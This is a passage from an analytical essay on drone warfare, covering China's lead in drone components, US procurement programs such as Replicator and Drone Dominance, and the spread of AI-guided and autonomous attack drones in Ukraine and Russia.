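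The Pentagon seems to find the idea persuasive, since it has been talking to General Motors and Ford about building military drones. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (2026) reports a response to those talks by Zhang Guoxi, a Chinese international relations scholar, in the state-affiliated Global Times. He argues that American defense companies merged and closed spare capacity after the Cold War, and that many smaller suppliers and skilled workers disappeared as civilian manufacturers moved abroad. He adds that a carmaker already struggling to compete in electric vehicles has little reason to divert engineers to a weapon that the next government may stop buying.

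Zhang was writing for a newspaper that often emphasizes American decline, but his point about incentives is sound. In November 2026 neither carmaker had signed an agreement. The argument from 1942 also applies less well to peacetime, because in 1942 the US government could ban civilian car production and order companies to make weapons. China's government has more power over its companies in peacetime than the US government does.

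Some civilian drones need little conversion for military use. In 2022, Ukrainian soldiers attached 3D-printed holders to DJI Mavics and dropped grenades on Russian columns. Ukraine's heavy bomber drones closely follow the design of crop-spraying drones and use powerful, weatherproof motors from a supplier in Shenzhen. Tollast cites an estimate that farmers in China had 251,000 crop-spraying drones in 2024. If China's army requisitioned a tenth of them, it would have about 25,000 potential bombers before any factory changed its production.

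Those drones would still need bombs, trained crews and radios that can resist jamming. Civilian drone makers do not produce explosives or fuzes, and published prices for FPV drones often leave out the explosive charge, the pilot's goggles and the labor. If China made 500,000 attack drones a month, it would need as many warheads. DJI's sales are not evidence that China's arms industry could supply them, though it may be able to.

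Quality could be a problem too. One of Tollast's interviewees said that some Chinese companies find it cheaper to replace a customer's faulty part than to test each batch before shipping. A photographer can usually wait for a replacement, but a soldier in combat may not be able to. Jajcay's team in Ukraine had to ground about a quarter of its drones because of faults.

Even with these problems, China would start far ahead. Trent Emeneker, a retired Marine Corps pilot, told Bloomberg that the United States would need to make a million drones a month in a major war. That is 250 times what the three leading American companies were making in mid-2025.

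### What China has already restricted

China has used its control of parts several times since 2022, though it has never stopped selling them altogether:

- In 2023 it restricted exports of graphite, which batteries need.
- In June 2024, and again that December, it publicly repeated its ban on exporting drone technology for military use.
- In late 2024 it cut off battery supplies to Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio had to ration its batteries.
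- By November 2025 it was restricting germanium exports and closely checking Ukraine's purchases of magnets.

The restrictions have hurt Ukraine more than Russia. Direct trade in complete drones already favored Russia in the first half of 2023, when Chinese companies shipped $14.5 million worth to Russia and about $200,000 worth to Ukraine. These figures leave out the much larger trade through other countries and the trade in parts. In 2023 Ukraine's prime minister claimed that his country was buying 60 percent of DJI's production, which is hard to believe unless he meant a particular model.

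Both sides coped mostly by buying through intermediaries. The United States tried to interrupt this trade, and in 2023 it imposed sanctions on a company in the United Arab Emirates that was reselling DJI drones to Russian importers. Sometimes the two armies competed for the same goods. A Ukrainian drone operator told Tollast that one shipment from China in late 2022 never arrived because someone intercepted it in a third country, and that his side then lost a bidding war with the Russians for it. More recently, Russians have outbid Ukrainian buyers of fiber-optic cable even after a seller had accepted the Ukrainians' offer.

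Both countries have also tried to make more parts themselves, with mixed results. Ukraine now assembles flight controllers and thermal cameras. Russian companies advertise their drones as domestic products, but some have motors that still carry Chinese brand names. When Ukraine's Bulava drone unit took apart a recent Russian FPV drone, it found batteries and motors that came at least partly from China. Ukraine still needs Chinese parts too. In August 2026, it reportedly obtained an exemption from European Union rules so that it could buy them, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026).

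A manufacturer can also influence a war through software. DJI sold a device called AeroScope that showed where a drone's pilot was, and Russian troops could use it to find Ukrainian crews. DJI said it could not switch the function off. Ukrainian programmers eventually changed the software on their drones so AeroScope could no longer locate them.

None of this stopped Ukraine from expanding production. It assembled about 600,000 FPV drones in 2023 and planned to buy more than seven times as many in 2025. Chinese restrictions caused delays and probably contributed to a shortage that had tripled the price of some parts by early 2024. But Ukraine's experience may be a poor guide to what would happen to the United States. China was not at war with Ukraine, and its companies made money from both sides. In a war with the United States, China would have strong reasons to enforce a complete ban and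 to threaten countries that resold its parts.

Smugglers would still get some parts through, as they have to Russia despite Western sanctions, but the United States could not count on getting millions of motors and batteries that way. The Next Web estimates that a new battery plant takes two to four years to build and a rare earth processing plant three to five. Experts who spoke to the Journal thought that building the whole supply chain, from mines to mass production of motors and batteries, could take a decade or more.

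### How the United States has responded

Congress's first step was a 2020 defense law that bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, cameras, radios, control software or gimbals (the mounts that hold a camera steady). These are mostly parts that could collect data or send it to China. The law did not cover motors and batteries, even though American companies depend on China most for those parts. The government did not bar Chinese motors from its system of approved drones until 2026.

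To help buyers, the Pentagon keeps a "Blue List" of drones whose supply chains it has checked. The list contained 67 models in June 2026, and a related catalog listed 135 companies that sell approved parts. Many other companies sell drones and parts to the government based on their own statement that they follow the rules.

The government has since restricted civilian drones too. Congress had ordered a security review of DJI by December 23, 2025, with an automatic block if no agency completed one, and The Next Web reported that none did. That month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving the radios in new DJI models, and companies cannot import or sell a drone without that approval. The block also covers new drones and important parts from other foreign countries. People can keep flying the drones they already own. DJI said the decision froze 25 new products and would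 cost it about $1.5 billion in sales, and it sued the commission in February 2026.

The FCC made exceptions, lasting until January 2027, for drones with at least 65 percent American content by cost. A drone can meet that standard with a Chinese battery and Chinese magnets, because these are only a small part of its cost. The exceptions therefore help American companies stay in business but do little to protect them from a Chinese embargo.

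Tariffs are another option. In July 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of drones and their parts threaten national security. A finding that they do would allow the president to impose tariffs on them. A tariff on finished drones helps American manufacturers compete with DJI, but a tariff on parts raises their costs until someone else can supply those parts, so the order in which the government imposes the two tariffs matters.

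These measures leave fewer cheap drones on sale. American drones for businesses and police departments cost $10,000 to $30,000, compared with $2,000 to $5,000 for similar DJI models. As a result, fewer Americans may learn to fly and repair drones, and hobbyists were an important source of pilots and builders in Ukraine. But the measures also give American companies a protected market for the first time. Skydio announced in April 2026 that it would spend $3.5 billion over five years, including more than $1 billion with American suppliers, and build a factory five times as large as its present one.

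People disagree about how far the United States still has to go in making its own drone parts. In May 2026, a Wall Street Journal survey of the parts in military quadcopters emphasized China's advantages in manufacturing and cost. The director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, complained that the article had left out dozens of American companies that now make drone parts.

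War on the Rocks then made its own count. It found about 36 American companies making airframes, 17 making flight controllers or their software, 16 making motors or rotors, 16 making cameras and sensors, 10 making batteries, and six making navigation systems that work without GPS. The director was right that dozens of companies exist. But the count includes companies that vouch for their own compliance, and a workshop that makes a few hundred motors counts the same as a factory that makes a million.

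A list of companies cannot refute the Journal's argument, which was about scale and price. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the public data on manufacturing capacity and supply chains needed to settle the matter largely do not exist. The Defense Innovation Unit has since sounded less confident. Its acting director, Travis Metz, told Bloomberg in October that the United States was starting almost from zero in cheap military drones, and the Pentagon's recent orders have not yet changed that.

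### From factories to military power

China's manufacturing lead has already helped weaker states inflict greater losses on stronger opponents. Ukraine could not have built millions of attack drones without cheap Chinese parts. Analysts told the Journal that Iran probably relies on China about as much as Russia and Ukraine do, though the newspaper could not establish how much Iran depends on Chinese parts. American forces may therefore face Chinese motors and chips in wars that China has no part in. The United States has little power to prevent this, because thousands of companies sell the parts as ordinary civilian goods.

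It is harder to show that the lead would help China defeat American forces. FPV drones cannot cross the Taiwan Strait on their own, let alone reach an American base in Guam. The United States would face the same limit and have to carry its short-range drones across the Pacific. Small drones would matter most once troops from both sides were fighting on the same piece of land.

China's lead in parts affects more kinds of weapons than its lead in finished quadcopters. Tollast notes that some longer-range Russian drones use the same components as small ones. For example, cameras made for FPV drones by a company in Shenzhen have turned up on Russia's version of the Shahed. The magnets used in drones also go into guided missiles, aircraft controls and some radars, so a Chinese embargo on them could slow production of the expensive weapons the United States has long relied on.

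Military-grade systems also need parts that civilian companies do not make. The best infrared sensors use materials such as indium antimonide, and CSIS reports that only a handful of Western plants produce them. This is an American strength, although a cheap drone with a mediocre camera can still destroy a truck. It would also be limited in a long war, because those plants would take years to expand.

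Drones also go out of date within months, as Bronk and Watling found in Ukraine. If China stored a million drones for a future war, many of them might not work against the jammers in use by then, and their batteries would lose capacity in storage. The ability to keep producing new drones therefore matters more than a large stockpile. This favors China, whose civilian drone companies already had 90-day design cycles a decade ago. But they design for photographers and farmers, while Ukrainian companies hear from soldiers within days about what failed.

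Motors and magnets keep much better than finished drones, which gives the United States a fairly cheap way to protect itself against a Chinese embargo. Each quadcopter needs 20 to 60 grams of magnets, so a million need only 20 to 60 tonnes. CSIS recommends modest reserves of magnets and battery materials for this reason. If the Pentagon stored finished motors and kept a few assembly lines running, it could add current radios and software when a war began. An embargo would then matter mainly if the war outlasted the reserve. Batteries would remain the weak point, since they need regular replacement even in storage.

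China would also have to get its drones to units that know how to use them. Writers in the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, argue that drone warfare moves too fast for the country's chain of command, and they cite Ukraine's Delta software as a better model. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that American analysts doubt the Communist Party will let frontline officers make decisions on their own. In Horowitz's terms, China has the money and the civilian industry to adopt drones quickly, but it may find it much harder to reorganize its military to use them. Its army has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how its officers would behave if they had only seconds to act and could not reach headquarters.

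## Can the United States build and field these machines in large numbers?

American officers have far more recent combat experience than Chinese officers, but the Pentagon has had trouble buying cheap drones in the numbers that modern wars use up. Its first large program, Replicator, was supposed to deliver thousands of machines within two years but delivered hundreds. A second, Drone Dominance, had received about 13,000 small attack drones by late August 2026, roughly as many as Ukraine uses in a day and a half. The United States has done better with a copy of Iran's Shahed drone and with equipment for stopping enemy drones.

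### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in August 2023. She pledged that within 18 to 24 months the Pentagon would field thousands of attritable, autonomous machines in the air, on land and at sea, and learn to buy such weapons faster. According to *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025), she was worried mainly about China, which could outbuild the United States in almost any kind of weapon. The schedule was ambitious for the Pentagon, which often takes more than ten years to get equipment to troops after signing a contract.

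Scharre says that Replicator had produced only hundreds of machines by its August 2025 deadline. DefenseScoop (2025) reported the same estimate from several current and former defense officials. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also gives this estimate, but attributes it to a single former official. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), so nobody outside the government can check the estimate.

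Some officials described the program more favorably. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth testified in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands of machines, according to Responsible Statecraft. Officials told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had put thousands more on contract. The favorable and less favorable accounts can both be true, since a drone on contract may be years from reaching a soldier, but Hicks had promised to field the machines.

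*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains much of the shortfall. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator. Hicks had chosen not to give the program its own budget because she wanted to avoid creating new bureaucracy. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines funded it instead and insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of their officers chose the weapons.

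Most of the drones Replicator delivered were Switchblades, a loitering munition that costs about $100,000, nearly three times as much as a Shahed. Switchblades had already struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. One Pentagon office managed the purchase of the aircraft and another managed its munition. Units received the new drones without guidance on how to fight with them.

### Drone Dominance

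In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the military to equip every squad with small attack drones by the end of September 2026. The resulting program, Drone Dominance, has $1.1 billion to spend on FPV-style drones over about two years. It buys them through four competitions, called Gauntlets, held about six months apart.

In each Gauntlet, companies bring their drones to a military base, where soldiers and marines fly them on simulated missions and score them. The Pentagon publishes the scores and orders more drones from companies that rank higher. It announces quantities and prices in advance, so companies know what they could sell before they invest in a factory. Companies that fail to qualify can try again in a later round. The Pentagon plans to increase its orders from 30,000 drones in the first round to 150,000 in a later one and lower its target price from $5,000 to about $3,000 per drone, according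 to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

The original overall target was more than 300,000 drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The Drone Dominance Program now promises more than 200,000 by 2027, and Kommersant, summarizing Bloomberg, puts the plan at about 250,000 by the end of that year.

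Twenty-five companies competed in the first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in Georgia in February and March 2026. Skycutter, a small British company with a factory in Atlanta, won, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). It scored 99.3 out of 100, nearly 12 points more than the runner-up, the California startup Neros. Skycutter's entry was a Ukrainian design that trails up to 12.4 miles of fiber-optic cable, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

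Officials have repeatedly said that the Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones after this round. Travis Metz, who ran the program, promised senators that number in March (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026) and said in June that the Pentagon had ordered them. But Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026) reported that the program's own website listed only 20,000 that month. The third-place company, Napatree, had not received a contract.

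By August 25 the website listed orders for 22,320 drones, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Perennial Autonomy had taken Napatree's place. The increase of about 2,320 is close to what a third-place finisher would get, since Neros received an order for 2,400 in second place. The Pentagon had also promised Neros a bonus order for 2,000 more drones. Even if the website's total leaves those out, the Pentagon had ordered fewer than 25,000, so 30,000 was probably a planned number that officials kept presenting as the actual one.

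The companies were supposed to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months they had delivered 13,440, or 60 percent. Only three of the 11 had delivered all of theirs: Neros, Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon Aerospace. The military inspects the drones before it accepts them, and it had not yet accepted any from Skycutter or Ukrainian Defense Drones. Kommersant reported that still only three companies had filled their orders by the middle of September, two weeks before Hegseth's deadline for equipping every squad.

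Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries and other parts made outside China. Program officials knew about the shortage and placed large orders partly to encourage companies to make more parts. At the March hearing, Senator Jack Reed asked whether the Pentagon was building real industrial capacity or creating demand that would outstrip supply. The August deliveries suggest that demand has outstripped supply so far.

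Price has been less of a problem. The Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 Neros drones, or roughly $2,125 each, which is four to six times the price of a basic FPV drone in Ukraine. That gap is far smaller than the one claimed by a drone manufacturer who told CNN that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive," a figure that Steckler repeats.

The second Gauntlet took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. Soldiers flew 23 models from 19 companies on 1,858 flights. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of the drones in the first round had reached 10. The companies had clearly increased their drones' range in half a year, though this comparison may exaggerate the improvement, since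 a model could count as a success even if some of its flights fell short.

The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of its competition. Neros will supply 14,000 and Perennial 8,000 (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*). Perennial won this order even though the August tracker showed no deliveries from its first one. The tracker may have been incomplete, since Perennial had supplied many other drones directly to American units. But when a competition ranks companies mainly on how well their drones fly, the biggest orders can go to companies that cannot fill them on time.

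In the first round, the companies delivered a combined 2,500 or so drones a month. If they get five months for the second round, they will have to deliver a combined 12,000 a month. The third Gauntlet should begin in the spring of 2027, after a smaller contest for drones that drop bombs.

Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day in late 2025, so the 60,000 would last less than a week in a war like that one. In Texas Standard's *As small attack drones become vital in warfare*, Kateryna Bondar, who studies drone warfare at CSIS, says the United States most urgently needs drones for training and for working out new tactics. She says even 300,000 would be "definitely not enough" for a war but a good first step. A few tens of thousands are enough for training. The size of these early orders matters less than whether the factories can multiply their output quickly.

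### Longer-range drones and uncrewed jets

The most successful American program so far is LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, developed it from a target drone that imitated the Shahed so American troops could practice shooting down Shaheds. The target version has a range of about 500 miles and carries up to 40 pounds, according to Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*. It weighs at most 180 pounds, less than half as much as a Shahed.

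SpektreWorks received a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, which would buy about 850 of its drones at $35,000 each. By December the military had sent a squadron of them to the Middle East, and it first used them in combat on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Steckler attributes the speed to the company being small and specialized. It may have had as few as 15 employees. The company also started with a design that Iran had proven and a target drone it already knew how to build. It is uncertain how many drones the company could make in a long war.

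In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year for about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The rest included more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

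Iran launched about 4,400 attack drones in the first 39 days of the war. At that rate, 1,300 drones would have lasted less than two weeks. But the United States also has bombers and cruise missiles, so it depends less on attack drones than Iran does. The large purchase of defensive equipment addresses the weakness that Iran exposed at American bases. The Pentagon says these deliveries turn the cost-exchange ratio in America's favor, but it gave no figures on how many drones the new systems had stopped. "Counter-drone system" can mean anything from an interceptor drone to a jammer, so the number of items is a poor measure of how many attacks they could defeat.

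The Air Force is buying much more expensive machines, uncrewed jets called collaborative combat aircraft that will fly with its fighters. Its secretary, Troy Meink, said in September that it intends to have at least 500 of them by 2032. General Atomics and Anduril have both begun producing them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The Air Force has aimed for a price of about $30 million each, roughly a third of what an F-35 costs, and officials say the aircraft are costing less than that target.

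The Air Force asked for $996.5 million for 2027 to start buying these jets. At $30 million each, that would pay for no more than 33. To have 500 by 2032, the Air Force would need to buy more than 80 a year on average, so its budget for them would have to grow quickly.

Two other Air Force plans are closer to precise mass. The Air Force wants a cheaper replacement for the Reaper, with 100 in service by 2029 and 500 by 2032. It also wants to buy nearly 28,000 inexpensive cruise missiles over five years to overwhelm enemy air defenses, with production due to start in the fall of 2026. If it succeeds, the United States will have large numbers of weapons with a much longer range than an FPV drone.

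### How much money is involved?

The 2025 law that funded Drone Dominance set aside $2.5 billion for small drones of all kinds. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the budget request for 2027 contains about $55 billion for autonomous weapons, including $17 billion to buy uncrewed machines. Congress had not approved the request by the end of October. The table compares these sums with the prices of crewed weapons.

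| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Drone Dominance, over about two years | $1.1 billion |
| Uncrewed jets, first purchases, 2027 request | $1.0 billion |
| All purchases of uncrewed machines, 2027 request | About $17 billion |
| All spending on autonomous weapons, 2027 request | About $55 billion |
| Whole defense request for 2027 | $1.5 trillion |
| One new destroyer | About $2.5 billion |
| One F-35 fighter | $80–90 million |

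Drone Dominance therefore costs less than half as much as one destroyer, or about as much as a dozen F-35s. All autonomous weapons would account for less than 4 percent of the defense request, and purchases of uncrewed machines for about 1 percent. Steckler notes that the F-35 program's costs have grown $250 billion beyond the Pentagon's original plan. That overrun is more than four times the 2027 request for autonomous weapons.

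These comparisons do not prove that the United States spends too little on drones, because a cheap weapon should take up a small share of the budget. At $5,000 per drone, $17 billion would buy more than three million, if manufacturers could make that many. But the Pentagon is still adding drones to a force built around crewed ships and aircraft, and it has not shifted most of its money away from those ships and aircraft.

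### Why has progress been slow?

Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups. He wrote about autonomous drones, but most of the obstacles also affect drones that people fly.

- **Technical problems:** small drones cannot carry the computers and batteries that reliable autonomy requires.
- **Cultural inertia:** officers prefer the aircraft and ships on which they built their careers.
- **Bureaucratic processes:** setting requirements and signing contracts takes years.
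- **Political obstacles:** Congress protects old programs and often passes budgets late.
- **Industrial challenges:** American factories lack parts, and their workers cost much more than Ukraine's.
- **Testing and evaluation:** the military has to establish that a weapon works before troops rely on it.
- **Integration:** units need training, tactics, supplies and radio frequencies for each new machine.
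- **Oversight:** people have to approve missions and decide when to use force.

His best example of cultural inertia comes from his own service. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander said that the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an aging reconnaissance drone, but only as a stopgap for the scout helicopters it was retiring. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Helicopter crews were too busy to manage it from the cockpit, and some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war.

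The Army had resisted giving drones a role of their own, and it then refused to admit that this use of them did not work. It kept the program going for about a decade. Junior officers had few ways to report that it was failing, and the Army rewarded units that persisted. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea.

Congress can also keep old equipment in service, and can make a drone as hard to retire as a crewed aircraft. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, and spend the money on one better able to cope with jamming. Congressional committees have repeatedly blocked the retirement because they were dissatisfied with the Air Force's plans for a replacement.

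Bureaucratic delay has been less of a problem recently. The Pentagon asked companies for Drone Dominance proposals in December 2025, and Metz announced the first orders less than three months later. The Pentagon has abolished its slow process for approving requirements and given single offices control over whole groups of weapons, which should prevent the divided responsibility that hampered Replicator. But it lost about 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025, including experienced procurement staff. Drone Dominance mostly avoided the paperwork that had slowed Replicator, but then faced the shortage of parts.

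Labor costs will be hard to reduce. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Builders of uncrewed ships are competing for engines with data center companies, which are buying the same ones in bulk for generators.

Testing can delay a weapon for years. The Navy ordered an uncrewed helicopter called the Fire Scout in 2012 to meet an urgent need. It first flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to get rid of it in 2024. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed machines from as long as two years to as little as two weeks. If a drone fails, "we simply stop using it," a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler.

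That approach works for a $500 drone but not for a $30 million jet, and weak testing also causes problems. Steckler writes that the Switchblade was unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine partly because its early tests were too limited. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its weapons testing office's staff cut by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Steckler thinks the Pentagon should have expanded the office instead.

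Integration may take longest, because units need skilled pilots as well as drones. The Army started a three-week course for small attack drones in 2025 and runs it six times a year. Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The Pentagon also plans to create a command for autonomous warfare, led by a four-star officer, by October 2027. The command could produce the shared tactics that Replicator lacked if the services give up some control.

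### Can the Pentagon move faster in a war?

The United States has fielded equipment quickly when its troops were dying. Starting in 2007, it delivered about 10,000 mine-resistant vehicles in roughly 18 months to protect soldiers from roadside bombs. But troops had been asking for them for years, and Steckler writes that the delays led to hundreds of deaths. The vehicles were also essentially heavy armored trucks, which American companies already knew how to build. A factory making autonomous machines cannot expand as quickly if it has to wait for another factory to start making the motors.

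The same limit applies to the Pentagon's talks with General Motors and Ford. Carmakers could assemble many drones, but they would help most if they also built or financed plants for the parts.

Steckler expects a major war to remove political obstacles first, because Congress would approve money with little argument. Paperwork would shrink soon afterward, and officers would abandon old habits once they saw the harm in keeping them. Ukrainian leaders initially dismissed FPV drones as crude, then changed their minds when their troops needed them. But making magnets and training pilots would still take time, however urgent the need. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, which many countries had flown for decades. The first arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could use them consistently.

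Even the mobilization for the Second World War, the usual model for rapid American production, had a head start. Many factories were already expanding when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, because the United States had spent two years supplying other countries. It also put some weapons into service before they were ready. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and engine trouble destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did.

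## Who gains as the machines need less human control?

If the United States had to use small drones on Ukraine's scale, it would run short of skilled pilots, among other things. Drones that need less piloting would ease that shortage, but they would also ease it for every other country. Who gains depends largely on whether the American lead in artificial intelligence carries over to weapons. So far that lead has helped far more with planning air strikes than with the drones themselves.

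### What drones can do alone

The most common kind of automation is terminal guidance, the software that steers many Ukrainian drones to a target their pilot has already picked. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, said such systems typically took over for the last 100 to 300 meters, and sometimes for two kilometers.

Long-range drones can navigate without GPS by matching images, a technique American Tomahawk cruise missiles already used in the 1980s. The equipment has since become small and cheap. According to a Ukrainian study, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), the control unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms and has a 25-megahertz processor. For the same job, newer Russian drones use a computer the size of a credit card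 that runs at least 60 times faster. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts the price of such a computer at about $100.

Recognizing targets takes more computing power. Software learns from many example images to pick out a tank or a fuel truck. It often runs on the Jetson Orin, a computer module that the American company Nvidia makes for civilian robots and that costs a few hundred dollars. Usually the software proposes a target and a person approves it. Molfar and AIN point out that Russia already has the hardware and software to skip that approval, so whether it does is mostly a matter of choice.

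### Drones that choose their own targets

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had been steering it, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. They had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, and investigators said its code showed what kinds of targets the drone could recognize.

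The operator had apparently sent the drone toward that gas station and left it to find the propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and never reached them, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was piloting these drones. It is less clear that they were autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. If a person picked the gas station and the drone only picked a tank inside it, a lawyer could argue that the drone attacked a group of targets a human had selected.

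The deaths were also not the first in the war caused by autonomous drones. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports only that experts think they were the first that Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. A Ukrainian unit had already killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test that became public about two years later, according to Toggweiler's article *Ukraine* for the Swiss news site Watson. More recently, Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea.

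In early December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones that use AI to detect targets. A Financial Times report, summarized by a Ukrainian site in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, cites Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, who said that a jammed drone of this kind normally keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, and that some versions simply strike anywhere. On December 3, one of the drones hit a shopping center and killed at least four people. It is unclear whether the drone or an operator chose the building, or whether the drone went astray.

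The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using Kyiv to calibrate its guidance software. Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against the city in 48 hours, all in daylight, which makes the drones easier for defenders to see but also helps the drones' cameras see their surroundings. Civilians' videos then show Russia what it hit.

Drones that can find and strike targets without continuous human control are still a small minority. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, estimated in March that they numbered in the thousands, compared with millions that people fly remotely. Ground robots are further behind. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade has only recently tried AI navigation on a ground robot during a combat mission.

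### Why there are few real swarms

The machines in a swarm share what they see and divide the work among themselves. Nobody has yet used a large swarm in combat. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only uncrewed machines, but its pilots coordinated them by watching shared video feeds. The Zaporizhzhia drones came as a group but sent no radio signals, so they could not have been coordinating by radio.

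Ukraine has automated part of the work of operating cargo drones. An operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The operator takes manual control of each drone only for the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026).

Horowitz told ChinaTalk that armies may not want swarms in every situation, because drones that communicate with each other send signals an enemy can jam or hack. Avoiding jamming was the main reason to make the drones autonomous. He imagined one person overseeing perhaps 50 drones that each fly the last two kilometers alone and never communicate.

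Silent drones waste some of their attacks, because several may pick the same target. Suppose six drones attack six fuel tanks, each picks one at random, and none misses. On average they will hit about four different tanks:

6 × (1 − (5/6)⁶) ≈ 4

When hundreds of drones attack an equal number of targets, the share of targets hit falls to about 63 percent. An attacker with cheap drones can make up for this by sending more of them. Communication between the machines helps more when each one is expensive or the targets are moving.

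China is practicing with swarms at sea. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, describes a March 2026 exercise in which uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted together using AI spread across the group, though they faced no real jamming or gunfire.

### What changes when jamming stops working

Jajcay's FPV team in Ukraine lost 31 of every 100 drones to enemy jamming and hit its targets with 43. If terminal guidance had saved all 31, the team could have hit its targets with as many as 74. The real gain would be smaller, because some jamming starts long before the pilot can see a target.

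Joshi's figures suggest a similar improvement. He said elite pilots hit 70 to 75 percent of the time and average ones perhaps 15 to 20 percent. With AI guidance the rate rose above 80 percent, and new pilots needed about 30 minutes of training. Some of this came from the companies that build the systems, so it may describe good conditions. But even a lower rate would change the price of a hit:

| Who flies the drone | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
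|---|---|---|
| Average pilot, $500 drone | 15–20% | $2,500–3,300 |
| Elite pilot, $500 drone | 70–75% | $670–710 |
| Beginner, $500 drone with a $100 guidance computer | 80% | $750 |

With automation, a beginner drone pilot's hits cost almost as little as an elite pilot's. At least in flying, automation therefore takes away part of the lead that skeptics of the drone revolution expect well-trained forces such as the US military to keep. Officers still have to find the enemy, move supplies and combine drones with other weapons, and training helps with all of these.

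Fiber-optic cable also defeats jamming, but each drone on a cable still needs a pilot. Autonomy also removes the need for one pilot per drone. Countries with few soldiers gain most from this, and Joshi mentioned Europe's shrunken armies in particular. A country with plenty of recruits gains less, although its factories could then build more drones than it has pilots for.

Better guidance mainly means that jammers will protect American bases less. Guns and interceptors will still work, and interceptor drones use similar software to steer their final approach. American drones would also get past enemy jammers more easily.

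Autonomy could also make up for a lack of satellite links. Molfar and AIN note that without a system like Starlink or a chain of radio relays, a long-range drone can attack only fixed targets whose coordinates its operator already knows. A drone that can recognize targets itself could search an area for moving ones. The United States already has satellite links for this, so this ability is most useful to countries that lack them.

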